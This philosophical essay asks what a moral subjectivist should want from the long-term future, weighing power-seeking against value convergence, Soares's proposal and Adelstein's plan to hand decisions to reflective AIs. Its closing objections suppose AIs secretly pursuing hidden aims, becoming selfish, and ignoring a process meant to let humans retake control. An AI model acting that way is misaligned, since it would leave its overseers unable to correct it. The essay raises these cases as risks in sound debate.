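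The examples of cars and crowds show that individuals can easily do harm when bodies are fragile. They are weaker evidence about a civilisation that can repair bodies, store copies of minds, and settle so many stars that no accident could destroy all its settlements. However, the same technology could make some mistakes much worse. For example, a company might run a trillion copies of a digital worker whose designer didn't realise it could suffer.

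Shulman suggested in reply to a commenter that people might pay to make up for such harms, as some now buy carbon offsets. Creating happiness efficiently could be so cheap that the happiness created by a passionate minority could outweigh a much larger amount of suffering caused by carelessness. That would satisfy a subjectivist who subtracts bad from good, but not one who thinks that nothing can make up for torture.

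Threats are harder to fit into MacAskill's argument. He expects bad futures to be less extreme than they could be, because the people who cause them are trying to achieve something else. Alice, who threatens Bob only to get his resources, is also trying to achieve something else. But the more Bob would hate what she threatens to do, the more he will give up to prevent it, so she has a reason to look for whatever he would consider worst.

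## What a subjectivist should want and do

A subjectivist who can't count on trade, competition or other people's good intentions could decide to rely on herself. Suppose she has a linear view that hardly anyone else would share after reflection. Resources are then worth a great deal to her if she controls them and almost nothing if other people do. So it seems she should spend her life gaining money, office and influence.

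### The case for seeking power

Forethought takes this argument seriously, because the premises come from its own essays. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that if someone knew that beings with different preferences almost never converge, they would have an argument for seeking power, though there might be other arguments against it. But nobody knows this, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should act much more on the assumption that humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge, because their best actions would achieve more if that were true.

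They support this with arithmetic. In a world without convergence, suppose she has a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if she had all the power. A lifetime of successful power-seeking might multiply her share by a hundred. The future would then be worth a millionth of what it could be, a gain of about one part in a million.

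Suppose there is broad convergence, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best feasible one. To add one part in a million, she has to raise the chance of survival by one part in 100,000, since 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001, or raise the value of surviving futures by slightly more than one part in a million. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that someone who devoted her life to either could do better than this, which doesn't seem far-fetched. If 5,000 people spent their careers on extinction risk and together cut it by ten percentage points, each would have contributed one part in 50,000 on average.

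The figures for power may even be too high. They are right only if all the value in the future grows in proportion to her power. But she started with a billionth of the power and a future worth ten times that, and nine-tenths of that value might come from other people who happen to share some of her values. Multiplying her own share by a hundred would then add only about one part in ten million.

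However, the comparison leaves out how likely each world is, and a subjectivist may think broad convergence very unlikely. Suppose she could add ten parts in a million through ordinary work if there is convergence, and one part in a million by seeking power if there isn't. For simplicity, assume each strategy achieves nothing in the other world.

| Her probability of broad convergence | Expected gain from seeking power (parts per million) | Expected gain from ordinary work (parts per million) |
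| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.1 |

Ordinary work is better as long as she thinks the probability of convergence is more than one in eleven. A realist could easily be that confident. A subjectivist who accepts the argument about free parameters might not be, and for her, seeking power could have the higher expected value.

It also permits the wrong people to seek power. MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for anyone who can multiply her power enormously, but someone who already has a lot of power doesn't need to multiply it by much to control a large share of the total. If a president controls a thousandth of all power, a hundredfold gain would give him a tenth. By the same reasoning, he should try to get it if he doubts convergence, even though everyone else would have good reason to stop him.

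Everyone else can use the argument too. Shares of power always add up to one, so if a billion people spend their lives trying to enlarge their shares, they can't all succeed, and they will all give up whatever else they might have done. They would do better to agree on limits to how much power anyone can gain, even if they agreed about nothing else.

Some of the ordinary work would help them do this. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and restricting how much of the solar system's resources a single country or company can seize. He also suggests that major new laws and institutions lapse unless renewed. These measures keep power spread out and decisions open, which helps a subjectivist who needs something to bargain with. They would therefore be useful to her even if values never converged, though the table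 assumes otherwise for simplicity.

MacAskill also argues that sharing the benefits of AI is in a leading country's own interest, since getting 80% of very large benefits is much better than an 80% chance of getting all of them. That is true for most people and governments, but someone with a linear view would value the two equally. She would need another reason to share, such as the damage a contest for all the benefits would do.

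### Comparing a world where people agree with one where they don't

Adding up these gains also requires a common scale. One part in a million is a millionth of what she alone would value most after reflection in the world without convergence, but a millionth of what nearly everyone would value most in the world with it. Adding them means counting these two amounts as equal, and a person who isn't sure which world she is in faces much the same difficulty as the person who divided her confidence among three utilitarian views.

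MacAskill says he cares more about what happens if there is convergence. He thinks he would be much more likely in that case to end up with strong preferences about the whole cosmos, whereas without convergence his reflective preferences would probably stay closer to today's common sense. He and Moorhouse present this as a second, much more debatable reason to focus on the world with convergence.

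This reason doesn't fit well with the arithmetic. If a person would have common-sense values in a world without convergence, a prosperous future run by other people might already give her most of what she wanted, rather than a hundred-millionth of the best she could hope for. She would have little reason to seek power, but that would be because she was fairly content, not because she could achieve more elsewhere.

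Another subjectivist could feel the opposite way. If she learns that nobody else will ever care about preserving languages that have lost their last speakers, she may think the matter more urgent, because nobody else will do anything about it. MacAskill's preference is no reason for her to care less, and neither of them is mistaken.

### Is a future full of strangers worth saving?

The same doubts about convergence led one writer on an online forum to conclude that we should heavily discount the possibility that values don't converge when making practical decisions. If values don't converge, what other people eventually want will not be close to what the writer would eventually want, so a future that humanity survives to build is much less likely to be near the writer's ideal. The writer's own values may also drift, so that tomorrow's self would want different things on reflection than today's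 self would. There also seems to be little reason to prefer a very imperfect future shaped by one's later self to one shaped by some other reasonable person.

A commenter objected that people's reflective values could differ and still be related to their present views, culture and background. A world without convergence could still be well worth saving if people got much of what they want through trade, or if like-minded people won the competition for the future. The commenter added that it isn't clear how to discount this possibility, because whether reflective people would agree may be more like an unsolved problem in mathematics than a coin toss. If the answer is no, it was always no, and someone who ignored that possibility would have planned only for a world that could not exist. The writer admitted that they didn't really believe in the world without convergence and hadn't properly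 explored its consequences.

Trade can reverse the discount for someone with a bounded view. Suppose trade would give her 90% of what she wants in a future without convergence. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 10,000 would then be worth 90 parts in a million to her. The same work would be worth 10 parts in a million if values converged but the future was worth only 10% of the best. But if her view is linear and she can find no hybrid goods, trade won't help her much, and the writer's discount still seems reasonable.

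The writer's worry about tomorrow's self can also be an argument against seeking power. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* begins with Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, so that powerful optimisation for slightly wrong values would leave the future nearly worthless. Yudkowsky was worried about AIs that might fill the universe with something like paperclips. Carlsmith asks why the argument should apply only to AIs. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect bliss might each see the other's universe as no better than one full of paperclips. And a person who reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion may never have quite the same values again. If every small difference in values would make the future nearly worthless, she can trust nobody with it except herself, exactly as she is now.

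Carlsmith doesn't hold this view. He thinks a great many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, and that all of the view's premises are open to question. But the view shows how much the argument for seeking power has to assume. Gaining power takes decades, and the work may change a person's values, as promotion changed those of Railton's worker. If small differences in values ruin everything, even a slight change in hers would mean that her power no longer serves the values she started with. If they don't, she may not need so much power, because other people's values might be close enough too.

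To avoid this, she would have to argue that her future self's values will stay much closer to her current ones than anyone else's will. The commenter mentioned that this is plausible if people's reflective values remain partly selfish or partial. A woman who wants good things for her own family will probably still want them in thirty years, while a stranger will want good things for his. It is harder to see why her views on what to do with distant galaxies would be as stable.

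### A future that is good on its own terms

Perhaps a subjectivist should instead want people in the future to work out their own values. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (Soares 2022) makes a proposal of this kind. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that a small group with powerful AI will have to take some drastic step to stop the technology from destroying everyone. He says the group must not then decide how the future goes. It should aim for a future that is "great on its own terms", without making permanent its own moral opinions or those of humanity today. He thinks it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had made their morals permanent.

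Soares wants the group to make the world safe, then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral growth. In a footnote, he says that his own values, fully worked out, include fairness, moral progress and humanity's ability to choose its own future. He therefore guesses that a future based on his reflective wishes would differ very little, if at all, from one based on everybody's, perhaps because on reflection he would choose to consult everybody.

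A commenter asked what "on its own terms" could mean. The present is better than ancient Rome by the commenter's standards, but the present has no standards of its own, because it can't care about anything. The standards people use to judge ways of reflecting are also preferences. Human values could develop in many directions, and no procedure for developing them is neutral, so whoever chooses one will influence where they end up. The commenter didn't think this was a disaster, only that Soares should present his ideal as something he cares about and not as a neutral standard.

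Someone defending Soares replied that Soares was not arguing for favouring the values of whoever controls the AI over other people's. The defender expected reflective people to agree about serious questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, and to disagree more about things like ice cream, where each can have what she likes. The defender also compared morality to chess, since two people can argue about the rules while meaning the same game. But someone unsure about the rules of chess can look them up. The commenter was unsure whether to care about the suffering of fish, and thought that learning everything about fish would not remove all of that uncertainty.

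For a subjectivist, the commenter is right about the standard, but Soares can keep his conclusion. A subjectivist can want people to choose for themselves, just as she can want them to be happy. A future that ignores her other preferences may then still be good by her standards, because people in it choose for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people just want more of the things they like, so it would be unwise to assume that everyone shares Soares's preference.

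The strength of a subjectivist's concern for other people's choices also matters. Suppose Leila gives each settled star system a value of 10, and gives a value of 1,000 to everyone having a free say in what happens to them. If people vote to leave 50 star systems empty, she loses 500 by accepting the vote and would lose 1,000 by overriding it, so she accepts. If they vote to leave a thousand empty, she would lose 10,000 by accepting, so she overrides it. The value she gives to a free say is fixed, while the value she gives to settlement grows with the number of systems, so she will override any vote that leaves enough of them empty. She can respect the larger vote only if she values a free say more when more systems are at stake, or if she treats other people's right to decide as a limit on what she may do.

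### Handing the decisions to AIs that reflect

In June 2026, Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, proposed leaving most important decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments, rather than to a powerful few or to humanity as a whole. He thinks people should do this only after they have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims, are good at philosophy, and have made less important decisions well. He thinks such AIs could be wiser, kinder and quicker than any human government.

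If there are moral facts, he expects the AIs to find and follow them. If there aren't, he wants them to act as a parliament of the theories that humans would reach after ideal reflection. Suppose half of humanity would become totalists, 30% would adopt a person-affecting view, on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% would become critical-level theorists. The AIs would decide as if each group held a matching share of the seats.

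Adelstein tells subjectivists to read his "right set of values" as their own. The parliament's compromise would fall far short of a world optimised for those values, but he guesses it would still be worth more than ten times as much as the unguided world he expects if humans stay in charge. So even without moral facts, a subjectivist might gain a great deal from the parliament. Adelstein thinks people would otherwise waste most of what they could achieve, because they rarely ask what would be best and often don't act on the answer when they hear it.

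A parliament could also go very badly for some of its members. Suppose there are ten regions of space like the one that the totalist and the critical-level theorist disagreed about earlier. The totalists fill five with huge populations of barely happy people, the person-affecting theorists leave three empty, and the critical-level theorists fill two with fewer, much happier people. The critical-level theorists then value their own two regions at 10 billion and the totalists' five at −245 trillion, so they would much rather everyone had left all ten regions empty.

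Their representatives would therefore have to persuade the totalists to create only better lives, but by the earlier figures, this would leave the totalists with 1% of what they wanted from their regions. Adelstein admits it is unclear how good a compromise would be according to each theory. He imagines huge numbers of digital minds who are well off according to every theory of well-being. If creating such minds takes few enough resources, this conflict might disappear.

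A subjectivist's share of the seats would depend on how many people agreed with her. If one person in a thousand would reach her values on reflection, people with those values would hold a thousandth of the seats. A hundredfold increase in her own power would gain her only a ten-millionth of all power, which is ten thousand times less. She might therefore do far better by supporting the parliament than by seeking power. But someone with values as rare as Tyler John's would have almost no representation.

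### Objections to the handoff

Many people would worry that reflective AIs would create a future alien to us. Adelstein answers that human values will drift anyway unless someone makes them permanent, which would be as bad as if the ancient Egyptians had made theirs permanent. He is right that a subjectivist can't expect to preserve today's values by refusing to hand the future to AIs. But she can still care about how far values drift and in which direction. If she expects humans to drift less from her values than AIs would, she has a reason to prefer that humans keep control.

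She might also dislike the way AIs reflect, for example if she would rather keep an untidy ethics than accept the enormous population of barely worthwhile lives that Parfit's argument leads to. Adelstein replies that if rationality requires coherence, she should welcome the pressure towards it, and if it doesn't, AIs that are good at philosophy won't insist on it. The second claim doesn't follow, because if reason leaves open how much to value coherence, an AI could prefer tidy theories without making a mistake, and whether it does may depend on how its makers trained it.

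A document that Adelstein praises shows the makers' influence. In it, the AI company Anthropic says it hopes that its model Claude will follow the true universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions developed in ways people endorsed. If there is no such consensus, it should follow the ideals in Anthropic's document, refined by further reflection. An idealising subjectivist who doubts convergence expects the last instruction to apply, in which case Anthropic's ideals would shape the future.

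There is no agreed way to test whether an AI is good at ethics. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, accepts that people generally can't verify answers to philosophical questions, and claims only that good AI philosophy is reasonably likely. In Forethought's podcast, he discusses training AIs to reason in different ways and seeing whether they agree. Moorhouse doubts that AIs can evaluate their own philosophy well enough. Agreement among the AIs would reassure a realist more than a subjectivist, who wants to know whether they have understood what she would endorse. She can't compare their answer with her idealised self's, and if they are persuasive enough, her accepting it will be little evidence that her idealised self would.

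Running the parliament also requires knowing what billions of people would think after reflection. One reader of Adelstein's proposal objected that this information doesn't exist. For example, he said that people keep telling him why he voted for Brexit, and they are always wrong. A superintelligent AI could interview everyone at length, but it would still have to choose an idealising process for each of them.

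Another reader was more worried about capture. Companies and governments can rewrite an AI's values in a way they can't rewrite a person's, so anyone who controlled the AIs would control every institution the AIs ran. Adelstein suggests handing over decisions only where AIs from several companies agree, with investigators checking for collusion, but the reader thought a small conspiracy could still manipulate them all. This objection should weigh heavily with a subjectivist, because a captured parliament would give her no more than an ordinary dictator would.

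Even AIs that nobody had captured might become selfish through reflection. They could decide to care only about their own ends and to cooperate only with others strong enough to be useful. They would then keep their bargains with one another, but humans would have nothing to offer them.

Adelstein would ideally make an early handoff reversible, through a legal process that let humans take back control. A subjectivist has particular reason to want this, since she may not find out how far the AIs' values are from hers until she sees their decisions. But the process would work only if the AIs obeyed it, and the AIs she would most need to take control back from, those that no longer cared what humans wanted, could ignore it.
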